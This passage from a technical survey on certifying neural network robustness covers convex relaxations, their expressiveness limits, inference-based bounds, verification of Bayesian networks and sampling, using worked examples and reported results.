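In the second row, the exact solver shows that the robust error is at most 34.37%, but the triangle bound shows only that it is at most 61.59%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network is robust but no method in the template can prove it. The full triangle bound takes enormously more computation than the one-pass verifier, yet it lowers the bound on robust error by less than 10 percentage points.

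The network in the third row has only one hidden layer, so slack can't build up from layer to layer, and its input set is a box, so the ranges of its neurons are exact. The gap of at least 29 points must therefore come entirely from treating the 500 neurons separately. In the last two rows the gap nearly closes because Wong and Kolter's training method made these networks easy to certify.

A further experiment estimated the largest radius at which an image has no adversarial example. On MNIST networks with ordinary training or training on attacked images, the attack succeeded at a radius 1.5 to 5 times larger than the one the relaxations certified. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training, the average radius was 0.0150 for the one-pass verifier, 0.0189 for the full triangle bound and 0.0527 for the attack. Untrained networks with random weights had gaps of a similar size,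 so training alone does not cause the gap. This evidence is weaker than the table's because it comes from only ten images per data set, and because the attack can miss adversarial examples at smaller radii, which may account for part of each gap.

### Relaxing neurons jointly

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of looseness in the template. It treats the ranges of neurons in the same layer as independent, computes each layer's ranges from the already loose ranges of earlier layers, and adds a little looseness at every unstable neuron. Semidefinite relaxation goes beyond the template because it constrains neurons in a layer together, but the triangle can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

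In the three-input example, the bound is loose only because the relaxation treats the neurons as independent. The three differences |x1 − x2|, |x1 − x3| and |x2 − x3| add up to twice the distance between the largest input and the smallest, so their sum is at most 2. The outputs of the six ReLUs therefore add up to at most 2, but the triangle relaxations allow 3. Adding the limit of 2 to the linear program as a single linear inequality raises the bound from −0.5 to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is the true minimum.

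Inequalities that each involve only three of the six neurons can also achieve this. Consider ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x3 − x1). Their inputs add up to 0, so their outputs total half the sum of the inputs' absolute values, and this total is at most 1. The triangle relaxations allow a total of 3/2. The other three ReLUs satisfy the same inequality, and the two inequalities together give 0.5 again.

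Relaxing the ReLUs two at a time does not improve on the triangle relaxation's bound of −0.5. The triangle relaxation reaches this value at the point where all inputs are 1/2 and all six ReLUs output 1/2. For any two of the six neurons, this point is the average of two real runs of the network. For ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x3), for example, the runs are (1,0,1), where only the first neuron outputs 1, and (0,1,0), where only the second does. Any convex constraint on the two neurons that holds for all real runs must therefore allow the point. The same is true for some groups of four. For example, the ReLUs for x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x1 − x3 and x3 − x1 all average 1/2 over the runs (1,0,0) and (0,1,1).

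So the choice of group matters as well as its size, and a layer with 1,000 unstable neurons has about 166 million possible groups of three. Larger groups also take more work to relax, because k ReLUs have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons and the convex hull has to cover them all.

The limiting case relaxes the entire network at once, replacing the set of all pairs (x, f(x)), for x in the box, with its convex hull. The network's output is the last coordinate, which is a linear function on the hull, so its minimum over the hull equals its minimum over the original pairs, p*. In the three-input example, the last coordinate of every point in the hull is an average of values of f. These values are all at least 0.5, and f(1,0,0) = 0.5, so the minimum over the hull is 0.5.

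This argument works for every network, so convexity by itself loses no precision. The difficulty is in constructing the hull. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues remark that producing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. If we extend the example to n inputs and subtract |xi − xj| only for the pairs on some list, the inequality we need bounds the sum of these absolute values by some number K. Finding the smallest valid K is the maximum-cut problem from the previous section, with the listed pairs as the ones to separate. That problem is NP-hard, so writing down even this one inequality is as hard as the verification problem it would solve.

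### Keeping a neuron's inputs in view

Another way past the barrier takes less computation and still relaxes neurons one at a time. The triangle relates a ReLU's output y only to z, the weighted sum it receives. Many different inputs give the same z, so this loses information about how y depends on the individual inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore treat the weighted sum and the ReLU as one function of all the neuron's inputs, and find the convex hull of its graph when each input ranges over its own interval.

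For y = ReLU(x1 − x2) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The new relaxation replaces it with two inequalities:

y ≤ x1 and y ≤ 1 − x2.

The triangle's bound is the average of these two, so it is never tighter than the smaller one. At (1,1) the real output is 0, but the triangle allows y = 1/2. The second inequality forces y to be 0.

The general form is easiest to write down for a neuron with positive weights wi and inputs xi between Li and Ui. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the weighted sum (including the bias) when the inputs in I are at their lower ends and all others are at their upper ends. Whenever ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but lowering one more input h would make it negative, the following inequality holds:

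y ≤ Σ(i in I) wi(xi − Li) + ℓ(I)(xh − Lh)/(Uh − Lh).

For an input with a negative weight, the two ends of its interval swap roles. These inequalities, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the input intervals, describe the hull exactly.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the new relaxation's improvement over the triangle at a single neuron can grow in proportion to the number n of inputs. An example is y = ReLU(x1 + … + xn − n/2), where n is even and every input is between 0 and 1. At a corner of the box where half the inputs are 1 and half are 0, the actual output is 0. The triangle allows up to n/4 there, because the ReLU's input ranges from −n/2 to n/2 over the box. The new relaxation is exact at every corner, since a corner is not an average of other points in the box.

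There can be a great many inequalities: up to about 1.8 million for a neuron with 20 non-zero weights. But a solver needs only those that its current solution violates, and the most violated one is easy to find:

1. For each input, compute how far it has moved from its lower end towards its upper end, as a fraction of the interval.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, smallest first, and add them to I in that order for as long as ℓ(I) stays non-negative.
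3. The input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h. Check whether y satisfies the inequality for this I and h.

Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, and a refined version needs only on the order of n, so the linear program with all these inequalities at every neuron can be solved in polynomial time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a fast method that selects from the inequalities during linear bound propagation. In their tests it certified more than the full triangle bound, which is the best that methods in the template of Salman and colleagues can achieve. They built a second method that solves the linear program itself, and report that the two methods together certified more images in several cases than kPoly, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons jointly and needs more computation.

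On the three-input example, however, the relaxed bound stays at −0.5. Each of the six ReLUs may still output 1/2 at the centre of the box, since x1 and 1 − x2 are both 1/2 there. The relaxed problem now reaches −0.5 only at the centre, whereas with triangles it did so at every point of the box. The relaxation returns the true values at the corners. The remaining slack comes from combinations of neuron outputs that no relaxation of single neurons can exclude.

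### What each family can express

The experiments above take a network as given. Theorists have also studied whether the looseness comes from the network or from the function it computes, since many networks compute the same function and a relaxation may be exact on one of them and loose on another. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but on [−1, 1] the triangle relaxation gives an interval around 0 because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. The same relaxation is exact on a network that simply outputs 0.

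*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) summarises earlier theorems. For interval bounds, Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020 that, for every continuous piecewise linear function and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds accurate to within that error. However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev later found a continuous piecewise linear function for which interval analysis is inexact on every finite ReLU network that computes it.

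The triangle relaxation does better but still has limits. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network on which the triangle relaxation is exact. No such network exists for the two-variable function max(x1, x2). The obvious network for it is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, its maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5.

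(These impossibility results have to be read as asking for one network that gets exact bounds on every smaller box as well. On a single fixed box, a trick described below makes even interval bounds exact.)

A joint relaxation can bound the max function exactly. Mao and colleagues relax the output of the one unstable ReLU together with all the inputs to its layer. This adds the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, so the upper bound becomes x2 + 1 − x2 = 1. Nesting the same construction gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs. Mao and colleagues class this as a multi-neuron relaxation, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the same inequality for a single neuron. The inequality helps because it involves x2 separately, not only the difference x1 − x2. An older joint method, k-ReLU, considers only groups of unstable neurons with their own inputs, so with one unstable neuron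 it does no better here than the triangle relaxation.

### Why relaxing whole layers is still not enough

Mao and colleagues then ask what happens if computing time is no object. They consider the best possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the set of inputs that earlier constraints allow into a layer and forms the exact convex hull of that layer's input-output pairs. (Salman and colleagues also call their template layer-wise, but they let a layer's inputs vary independently over a box, so the hull is just one triangle per neuron.)

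With one hidden layer this relaxation is always exact, because the output is a linear function of that layer's values. It returns 0.5 on the three-input example. With two hidden layers it can fail. The construction that Mao and colleagues use in their proof amounts to the function

f(x) = 2|x| + 2|ReLU(x) − 1/2|, for x between −1 and 1.

The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x) and passes x along, and the second computes the absolute values. The true minimum is 1, which f attains for every x from 0 to 1/2. In the first layer, the inputs x = −1 and x = 1 give ReLU outputs 0 and 1. Their average, x = 0 with a ReLU output of 1/2, lies in the convex hull, although the real output at 0 is 0. From these values, the second layer computes |0| = 0 and |1/2 − 1/2| = 0. These outputs are correct for those inputs, so no valid constraint on the second layer can exclude them, and the relaxed bound is 0.

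Multiplying the output by T gives a gap of T, so the absolute error can be arbitrarily large on any input polytope with more than one point. Like any additive error, it depends on the scale of the output. Dividing f by 3, so that its values lie between 0 and 1, gives a gap of 1/3. Mao and colleagues state that the relative error can also be arbitrarily large. They report formalising all their results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

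Relaxing several consecutive layers together can give tighter results. For the function above, a window that covers the whole network restores the exact answer. But Mao and colleagues show that no fixed share of the layers short of all of them is enough for every network, not even 99%. They take a network like the one above and separate the part that produces the bent set from the part that uses it by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no window of the chosen share contains both parts, and the relaxation still allows the impossible average. Similar failures occur with the sigmoid and tanh activation functions. Real networks would not contain the inserted layers, so the theorem does not indicate how many layers one needs to relax together on a typical network.

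Mao and colleagues call this result a universal convex barrier and conclude that no convex relaxation can be a complete verifier by itself. This conclusion is broader than their proofs, which cover only relaxations whose constraints each span less than the whole network. The hull of all input-output pairs and the completely positive formulation from the previous section are both convex and have no gap. Both link all layers at once, and nobody knows how to compute with either efficiently.

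### What it takes to make them complete

The same paper contains two positive results, and both have demanding requirements. According to one of them, for every ReLU network and input polytope there is another ReLU network that agrees with it on the polytope and on which the best layerwise relaxation is exact. The proof in the current version appends a few neurons that clip the output to the range between its true minimum m and its true maximum M. One way to write such a clip is

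g(x) = M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f(x) − m)).

On the polytope, g equals f. The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one outputs a value between 0 and M − m, and g stays between m and M however loose the bounds on f are. Building this network requires already knowing the true minimum, so it doesn't help a verifier. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is impractical and present it as a result about what networks can express.

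The theorem does not separate joint relaxations from single-neuron ones, because on one fixed input set every relaxation considered here can be exact for every such function. The argument for the clip uses only the range of each ReLU, so even interval bounds on g are exact. The max function is better evidence that joint relaxations are stronger. The network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) computes it without having the answer built in, and a joint relaxation of this network is exact on every box inside the unit square. No network for max makes the triangle relaxation exact on all of those boxes.

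The other positive result concerns branch and bound. If we split the input set into convex polytopes and each part remains a convex polytope through every layer, the layerwise relaxation is exact on every part, and the smallest of the bounds is p*. Mao and colleagues prove that this never requires more parts than branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation. On the three-input example, the layerwise relaxation needs one part, while the triangle relaxation needs six, one for each ordering of the inputs, because its bound stays at −0.5 on any part where some pair of inputs can occur in either order.

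The comparison depends on the stopping rules. In the theorem, the single-neuron method may stop splitting a part only when every neuron in it is stable. A practical verifier discards a part as soon as its lower bound is positive, which is often much earlier. The theorem also counts parts rather than computing time, and solving six small linear programs can take less time than computing one convex hull. Mao and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm to future work, but they cite an experiment by Ferrari and colleagues (2022) in which applying weaker joint constraints before splitting improved overall performance.

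## Minimisation as probabilistic inference

The relaxations described so far make the minimisation easier by enlarging the set of network behaviours. Another approach, from statistics and physics, turns f into a probability distribution whose most probable point is the minimiser of f. Finding that point is a standard inference problem with many approximate methods. Some of these methods return lower bounds on p*, some return upper bounds, and others return estimates that may be above or below it. The probabilistic approach also extends to networks with random weights or inputs, where a specification can concern an average or a probability as well as a worst case.

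### Turning f into a distribution

Take a finite list of N candidate inputs and a number T > 0, which physicists call the temperature. Give each candidate x the probability

P(x) = exp(−f(x)/T) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−f(x)/T) over all N candidates. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since exp(−f(x)/T) falls as f(x) rises, the most probable candidate is the one with the smallest f.

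Z also contains information about the minimum itself. Suppose the list includes a minimiser of f, so that the smallest value on the list is p*. The largest term in Z is then exp(−p*/T). All terms are positive, so Z is at least as large as this one, and there are N terms, so Z is at most N times as large:

exp(−p*/T) ≤ Z ≤ N exp(−p*/T).

Taking logarithms and multiplying by −T, which reverses the inequalities, gives

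p* − T ln N ≤ −T ln Z ≤ p*.

In the three-input example, some corner of the box attains the minimum, so the eight corners suffice as candidates. Six of them have f = 0.5 and two have f = 2.5. At T = 0.1, Z is 6 exp(−5) + 2 exp(−25), and −T ln Z is about 0.32, a lower bound on p* = 0.5 that proves the property. At T = 1, the bound is about −1.34, which is still valid but too low to prove the property.

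The error is at most T ln N, so a low temperature makes the bound tight even for a huge list. For an image with 784 binary pixels, ln N is about 543, so a temperature of 0.00001 keeps the error below 0.01. The difficulty is computing Z, which has 2^784 terms. Hazan and Shashua (2009), in *Norm-Product Belief Propagation*, note that exact inference is NP-hard, both for finding the most probable state and for computing the probabilities of single variables.

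The inequality also holds only for a finite list. If we replace the sum with an integral over a box of volume 1, Z becomes an average of exp(−f(x)/T). An average can't exceed the largest value, so −T ln Z is at least p* and becomes an upper bound. On the three-input example with T = 1, the integral gives 2.5 − ln 3, or about 1.40. A general network's minimum may lie between the candidates we choose, so a lower bound computed from a finite list holds only for that list.

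### Relaxing the search for the most probable state

Many distributions are products of factors that each involve only a few variables. Such distributions are called graphical models, and inference methods exploit this factorisation. In the three-input example, exp(−f(x)/T) is a constant times three factors, exp(|xi − xj|/T), one for each pair of inputs.

To find the most probable state with linear programming, we choose a distribution over states instead of a single state and minimise the average of f. The average is never below p* and equals p* when all the probability is on a minimiser, so the minimum average is p*. In the three-input example, the average depends only on how each pair of inputs is distributed, so the program needs variables only for the pairs and the single inputs. However, the pair distributions must come from one joint distribution over all the inputs. Martins, Aguiar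 and colleagues (2012) explain in *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* that the number of inequalities needed to express this requirement can grow faster than any polynomial.

The usual relaxation requires only that the pair distributions agree on the variables they share. For the three corner-valued inputs, let each pair be (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 1/2 each. Each input is then 0 or 1 with equal probability in both pairs that contain it, so the pair distributions agree. The two inputs in a pair always differ, so the average of f is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. No joint distribution has these pair distributions, because three values that are each 0 or 1 can't all be different. The relaxation has the same flaw as the triangle relaxation and gives the same bound.

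In *Tightening LP Relaxations for MAP using Message Passing*, Sontag, Meltzer and colleagues (2008) repair such mistakes by adding clusters. A cluster of three variables gets its own joint distribution, which the pair distributions inside it have to match. In the example, the one possible cluster contains all three inputs, and adding it raises the bound to 0.5, the true minimum. As with the joint ReLU relaxations, the work grows exponentially with the size of the group. Sontag and colleagues describe 97 protein design problems, of which the basic relaxation had found the most probable state in only 2. Each variable in these problems has around 100 states, so a single cluster of three has about a million joint states. They therefore add clusters one at a time, choosing the one with the largest guaranteed improvement.

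If the relaxed solution puts all its probability on one state, that state is a true minimiser. Otherwise the relaxed value is still a lower bound on the minimum over the candidates. (Papers on inference usually maximise the logarithm of the probability, so their relaxations return upper bounds.)

### Dual decomposition and message passing

Large problems need a faster method than a general linear programming solver. Dual decomposition splits f into parts, minimises each part separately and adds the minima. The sum is at most p*, because each part's minimum is at most its value at the input that minimises f. In the three-input example, f is the sum of three parts of the form 5/6 − |xi − xj|. Each has a minimum of −1/6, so the bound is again −0.5.

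How we split f affects the bound. For example, the constant function 0 is the sum of x and −x. If x can be 0 or 1, the separate minima are 0 and −1, so the bound is −1. If we move x from the first part to the second, both parts become 0 and the bound is exact. In general, we can add any function of a shared variable to one part and subtract it from another. The total stays the same, so every choice gives a valid bound, and we look for the choice that gives the highest bound.

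Message-passing algorithms do this by local updates. Each update, or message, adjusts how much of a variable's score each part receives, with the rest held fixed. In the algorithm of Sontag and colleagues, neither an update nor an added cluster can make the bound worse, so it is always safe to stop. They also read off a candidate state as the algorithm runs. If its value equals the bound, the candidate is a minimum and the search can end, because no state can have a value below the bound.

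As Martins and colleagues point out, such algorithms can get stuck below the best bound because the dual objective has kinks. Subgradient methods avoid this by changing all the multipliers at once, but they need on the order of 1/ε² iterations to get within ε of the best bound. Martins and colleagues add a quadratic term that penalises disagreement between the parts, which reduces the number of iterations to the order of 1/ε.

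### Bounding a network layer by layer

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to a network, with the neurons and layers as the parts. It drops the network's equations and adds their violations to the objective, each multiplied by a number, as the previous section described. To show the steps with a single ReLU, let f(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1. The true minimum of f is 0.

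1. Name the intermediate values and find a range for each. Here z = x lies in [−1, 1], and y = ReLU(z) lies in [0, 1]. The objective is y − x/2.
2. Drop the two equations and add their violations with multipliers μ and λ. The objective becomes y − x/2 + μ(x − z) + λ(ReLU(z) − y).
3. Collect the terms that belong to each variable: (1 − λ)y, (μ − 1/2)x and λReLU(z) − μz.
4. Minimise each group over its own range. The first two are linear, so their minima are at an end of the range: min(0, 1 − λ) and −|μ − 1/2|. The third has a single bend, so it is enough to check z = −1, 0 and 1, which gives min(μ, 0, λ − μ).
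5. Add the three minima. The sum is a lower bound on p*.
6. Change the multipliers in a direction that raises the bound, and repeat from step 4.

With λ = 1 and μ between 0 and 1, the bound is −|μ − 1/2|. Linear propagation gave the same bound for this function, with the slope α in place of μ, so the multiplier μ corresponds to the slope here. The bound is exact at μ = 1/2.

In a deep network, the multipliers for one layer appear only in the terms for that layer and its neighbours. Minimising over each neuron is still a separate problem in one variable. For a sigmoid or tanh neuron, the minimum is at an end of the range or where the derivative is zero, and Dvijotham and colleagues give formulas for it.

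Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, because the added terms are 0 on every real run of the network. Poor multipliers only make the bound loose. For λ = 2 and μ = 5, the sum in step 5 is −1 − 4.5 − 3 = −8.5, which is valid but too loose to be useful. If we stop the search at μ = 0.4, the bound is −0.1, which is as sound as the final one.

Two parts of the calculation can't be approximate in this way. The ranges in step 1 have to contain every value the real network produces, and the minimisation in step 4 has to be exact or err on the low side. If a gradient method in step 4 stops above one group's minimum, the sum may exceed p*.

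For ReLU networks, even the best multipliers only match the triangle relaxation, as the previous section explained. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore focused their experiments on networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons, allowing 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong label. They compared their upper bound on the share of digits that have an adversarial example with the share for which an attack found one. The bound nearly matched the attack's share for changes of up to 2 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. They also bounded how far the sum of two predicted digits can be from the correct sum when an attacker may divide a fixed budget of changes between the two images.

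### On which side each method errs

A verifier can prove a property only from a guaranteed lower bound on p*. The table groups the methods by whether they give such a bound. The entry for Z applies to a finite list of candidates that includes a minimiser.

| Method | Value it returns | Position relative to p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear programming relaxation, dual decomposition, Lagrangian dual | relaxed minimum, or a sum of separate minima | at or below |
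| Upper bound U on Z | −T ln U | at or below |
| Mean-field approximation | average of f under a simpler distribution | at or above |
| Sampling or attack | lowest value of f found | at or above |
| Loopy belief propagation | estimate of −T ln Z | either side |

The second and third rows follow from writing Z as a minimisation. The free energy of any distribution q over the candidates is the average of f under q minus T times the entropy of q. The entropy measures how spread out q is, from 0 for a single candidate to ln N for the uniform distribution. The smallest possible free energy is −T ln Z, and P attains it. Hazan and Shashua start from this fact, with T set to 1.

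A mean-field method minimises the free energy over only those distributions in which all variables are independent, so the result is at least −T ln Z. It can still be below p*. In the three-input example, if each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of f is 1 and the entropy is ln 8, so the free energy at T = 1 is about −1.08. This is above −T ln Z, which is about −1.34, but below the minimum of f, which is 0.5. The average of f alone, which is 1, is an upper bound on p*.

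To get a guaranteed lower bound, we have to enlarge the set of distributions or overstate the entropy. Tree-reweighted methods do both. They require only that the pair distributions agree on shared variables, and they replace the entropy with an average of the entropies of trees, which are graphs with enough pairs removed to leave no cycles. A tree leaves out some of the dependence between variables, so its entropy is never less than the true entropy. On the three-input example at T = 1, the bound is −1.60, a little below the exact value of −1.34. As T goes to 0, the entropy term disappears and only the linear program remains.

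Belief propagation is an older message-passing algorithm that estimates Z and the probabilities of single variables. It is exact when the graph has no cycles. On graphs with cycles, where it is called loopy belief propagation, its results are often surprisingly good according to Hazan and Shashua, but it may fail to converge, and its accuracy isn't guaranteed even when it does. Its fixed points are stationary points of the Bethe free energy, an approximation to the true free energy that can be too high or too low.

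Small examples with corner-valued inputs show both errors. On the three-input example at T = 0.1, belief propagation started from the usual uniform messages returns −0.50, which is 1.0 below the true minimum. For four inputs, let f be the sum of |xi − xj| over all six pairs. The minimum is 0, at the corners where all inputs agree. Uniform messages are already a fixed point, and the estimate at T = 0.1 is about 0.14, above the minimum. Subtracting 0.1 from f makes the minimum −0.1 and the estimate 0.04, so a verifier that relied on the estimate would declare a false property proven.

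A sound lower bound and any upper bound together bracket p*. On the three-input example, the Lagrangian dual gives a lower bound of −0.5, and the attack that stopped at (0.2, 0.4, 0.9) gives an upper bound of 1.1. Each bound can be improved separately. Adding the cluster of three inputs raises the lower bound to 0.5, and evaluating f at (1,0,0) reduces the upper bound to 0.5, so p* = 0.5. The exact Z alone would provide both bounds, since p* lies between −T ln Z and −T ln Z + T ln N, which are 0.32 and 0.53 at T = 0.1. Better inference can't always close the bracket, because the hardness proof in the next section applies to every efficient algorithm. A later section explains how to interpret a bracket that stays open.

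### Specifications about averages

Some specifications contain an average as well as a worst case. For example, we may know only that the random noise in a camera's images is bounded and has a certain spread. The verifier then has to bound the network's average output for every noise distribution that fits this description. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) treats such problems with a generalisation of the Lagrangian dual.

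In the ordinary dual, each multiplier penalises the difference between two numbers, such as z and x. If the network or its input is random, each layer has a distribution of values, and the equation we drop requires two distributions to be equal. Berrada and colleagues penalise the difference between the averages of some function λ under the two distributions. If the distributions are equal, this difference is 0 for every λ. So any choice of functions gives a valid bound, just as any choice of multipliers does in the ordinary dual.

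They also prove that the right functions make the bound exact when the specification concerns an average over outputs. The best λ at a given layer maps each possible value of that layer to the average final score that follows from it. One can define these functions backwards from the output, but evaluating the resulting bound is intractable in general, so practical versions use simple functions. Linear functions reproduce the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, and quadratic functions, with a suitable grouping of layers, reproduce the dual of the semidefinite relaxation.

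Berrada and colleagues give a small example, which needs a correction. A random input X0 is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X1 is a normal variable with mean X0² = 1 and variance 1, truncated to [0, 1]. The task is to bound the average of exp(−X1) from above. If we ignore the distribution, the best bound is 1, the largest value of exp(−x) on the interval. With a linear λ, the bound also depends on the mean of X1. Since exp(−x) lies below the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.37), its average is at most the height of the line at the mean. They take the mean to be 1 and get 0.37. But truncation lowers the mean to about 0.54, so the correct bound is 0.66. The exact average is 0.61, so the published 0.37 is not an upper bound. This error does not affect the theorem.

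They verified detectors that should recognise when an image belongs to none of the classes the network knows. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar image and a random unfamiliar one correctly. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, interval-style bounds guaranteed an AUC of 0% under small changes to each pixel. The functional multipliers guaranteed 29.5%, and an attack reduced the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst-case AUC is between these two values. The 29.5% guarantee is a large improvement, but it is still below the 50% AUC of random guessing.

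In a separate test on a digit classifier with bounded random noise, using more information about the noise distribution raised the guaranteed AUC. It was 5.4% when the verifier used only the bounds on the noise, 5.6% with linear multipliers, which use the mean, and 23.2% with an added exponential term, which also uses how quickly the tails fall off.

### Networks with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution to a posterior. The network's prediction is the average output of networks with weights drawn from the posterior.

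Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask for the probability that a network drawn from this distribution is safe on every input in a given set. They compute a certified lower bound as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights at random and put a box around it, with an interval for each weight.
2. Propagate the box of inputs and the box of weights through the network together, using interval or linear bounds. If the output bounds satisfy the specification, every network in the weight box is safe on every input.
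3. Repeat this many times and keep the safe boxes, arranged so that they do not overlap.
4. Add up the probabilities of the safe boxes.

The weights are now variables, so a neuron's input contains products of two unknowns. Intervals handle these with little extra difficulty, because the smallest and largest values of a product occur at endpoints of the two ranges. The method is sound for any choice of boxes, because it counts only weights proved safe. If the weights are independent, the probability of a box in step 4 is the product of the probabilities of its intervals, which shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. A box that covers 95% of the distribution of each of 100 weights contains only 0.6% of the networks. With 100,000 weights, a single box that holds half of the networks must extend about 4.5 standard deviations on each side of every mean.

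Wicker and colleagues used interval bounds to prove safety probabilities of 0.97 to 0.9999 for four properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons. Each proof took 26 to 136 seconds. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the proven probability was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images, but the allowed change per pixel was only 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level.

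Later methods search for safe weights more effectively. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) expand the boxes step by step in directions chosen using the network's gradient. They report bounds up to 40% tighter. *BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to probabilistic verification and splits on the inputs of neurons. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem, randomness during training. It bounds the probability that the trained parameters stay in a safe set when an attacker has altered the training data.

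The safety probability of Wicker and colleagues is stricter than most applications need. Suppose the posterior consists of three equally likely networks, and each fails on a different input. No network is safe on all inputs, so the safety probability is 0, yet at least two of the three are right on any given input. Berrada and colleagues instead verify the networks' averaged prediction, which is what a user sees. On six of the Bayesian digit classifiers from Wicker and colleagues, they certified 3 to 14 percentage points more images in this sense than linear bounds did, but used roughly 30 times as much computing time. *BNN-DP*, a 2023 paper that combines dynamic programming with convex relaxation, reports certified lower bounds 93% better on average than those of Berrada and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), in about a thousandth of the computing time.

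### The approximate posterior and the true one

All these certificates concern a distribution q that stands in for the posterior. The true posterior is the prior times the likelihood of the data, divided by a normalising constant, which is an integral over all possible weights. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes the usual approximation, a normal distribution that treats all weights as independent. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses the same approximation and draws 100 sets of weights from it to make predictions. This is a mean-field approximation over weights instead of inputs.

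A certificate therefore proves that networks drawn from q are safe with at least the stated probability. Some methods require bounded weights, which changes the distribution the certificate covers. Berrada and colleagues cut off each normal distribution at three standard deviations, and their guarantee holds for the truncated distribution. An ordinary normal variable falls outside that range 0.27% of the time, so a typical draw of 100,000 weights would include about 270 outside it. The guarantee also applies to the exact average over q. A deployed system that always uses the same 100 draws is a fixed ensemble and may behave differently.

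Nothing follows for the true posterior unless we know how far it is from q. Training chooses q to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains as a tractable substitute for minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The two are related by

ln(normalising constant) = ELBO + divergence.

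If we knew the divergence, we could transfer the certificate, because by Pinsker's inequality the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most the square root of half the divergence. But training gives us only the ELBO. An upper bound on the divergence requires an upper bound on the normalising constant, which plays the role of Z here, and mean-field methods give only lower bounds.

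The probability of safety can also differ greatly between q and the true posterior when the divergence is small. Suppose the true posterior has two separate peaks of equal weight, and q matches one of them perfectly. The divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If all networks in the matched peak are safe and all networks in the other are unsafe, a certificate can correctly give the probability of safety as 1 under q, although it is 1/2 under the true posterior.

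### Clean samples

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw n inputs independently from some distribution and check each one. If inputs fail with probability δ, the probability that all n pass is (1 − δ)^n, which is at most exp(−δn). For δ = 3/n, this bound is about 0.05. So if all n samples pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. If 1,000 samples all pass, the limit is about 0.3%. The calculation does not depend on the network's size or input dimension.

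This limit does not bound p*, because f can be very low on a very small part of the box. Consider ten inputs between 0 and 1 and a network with a single ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − 4 ReLU(x1 + … + x10 − 9.5).

At (1, …, 1) the ReLU outputs 0.5 and f = −1, so p* = −1 and the property is false. But f is negative only where the inputs add up to more than 9.75, which is about 3 × 10^−13 of the box. A million uniform samples will almost certainly all have f = 1 and pass, since the ReLU is inactive nearly everywhere. They support the correct conclusion that the failure probability is below 0.0003%. Replacing the factor 4 with 4,000 lowers the minimum to −1,999 but barely changes the sample results. A gradient attack that starts from a typical point also fails, because f is flat there. Interval bounds return the exact minimum of −1 in one pass.

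For a Bayesian network, one can sample weights instead of inputs. If a sound verifier proves each of n sampled networks safe on the whole input set, the 3/n rule applies to the safety probability under q. With 500 such proofs, that probability is at least 99.4% with 95% confidence. Attacks that find no bad input in the sampled networks don't justify this conclusion, because they may have missed one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, combine sampling with optimisation to approximate the set of possible outputs, with probabilistic guarantees. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) lists statistical confidence bounds for Bayesian networks separately from certified guarantees, which, unlike statistical bounds, can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

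## The proof that the minimum cannot be approximated efficiently

A relaxation bounds the true minimum p* from below, and an attack bounds it from above. On some networks, the methods described so far leave a wide gap between the two bounds. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can always close this gap. Under the same assumption, for networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, no efficient method can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 1/2 without looking at the network.

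### Trivial at one half, hard below it

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, study networks that take inputs from the box [0,1]^n and have outputs in [0,1]. The task is to return two numbers, one within δ of the network's smallest output on the box and one within δ of its largest. Their theorem has two cases:

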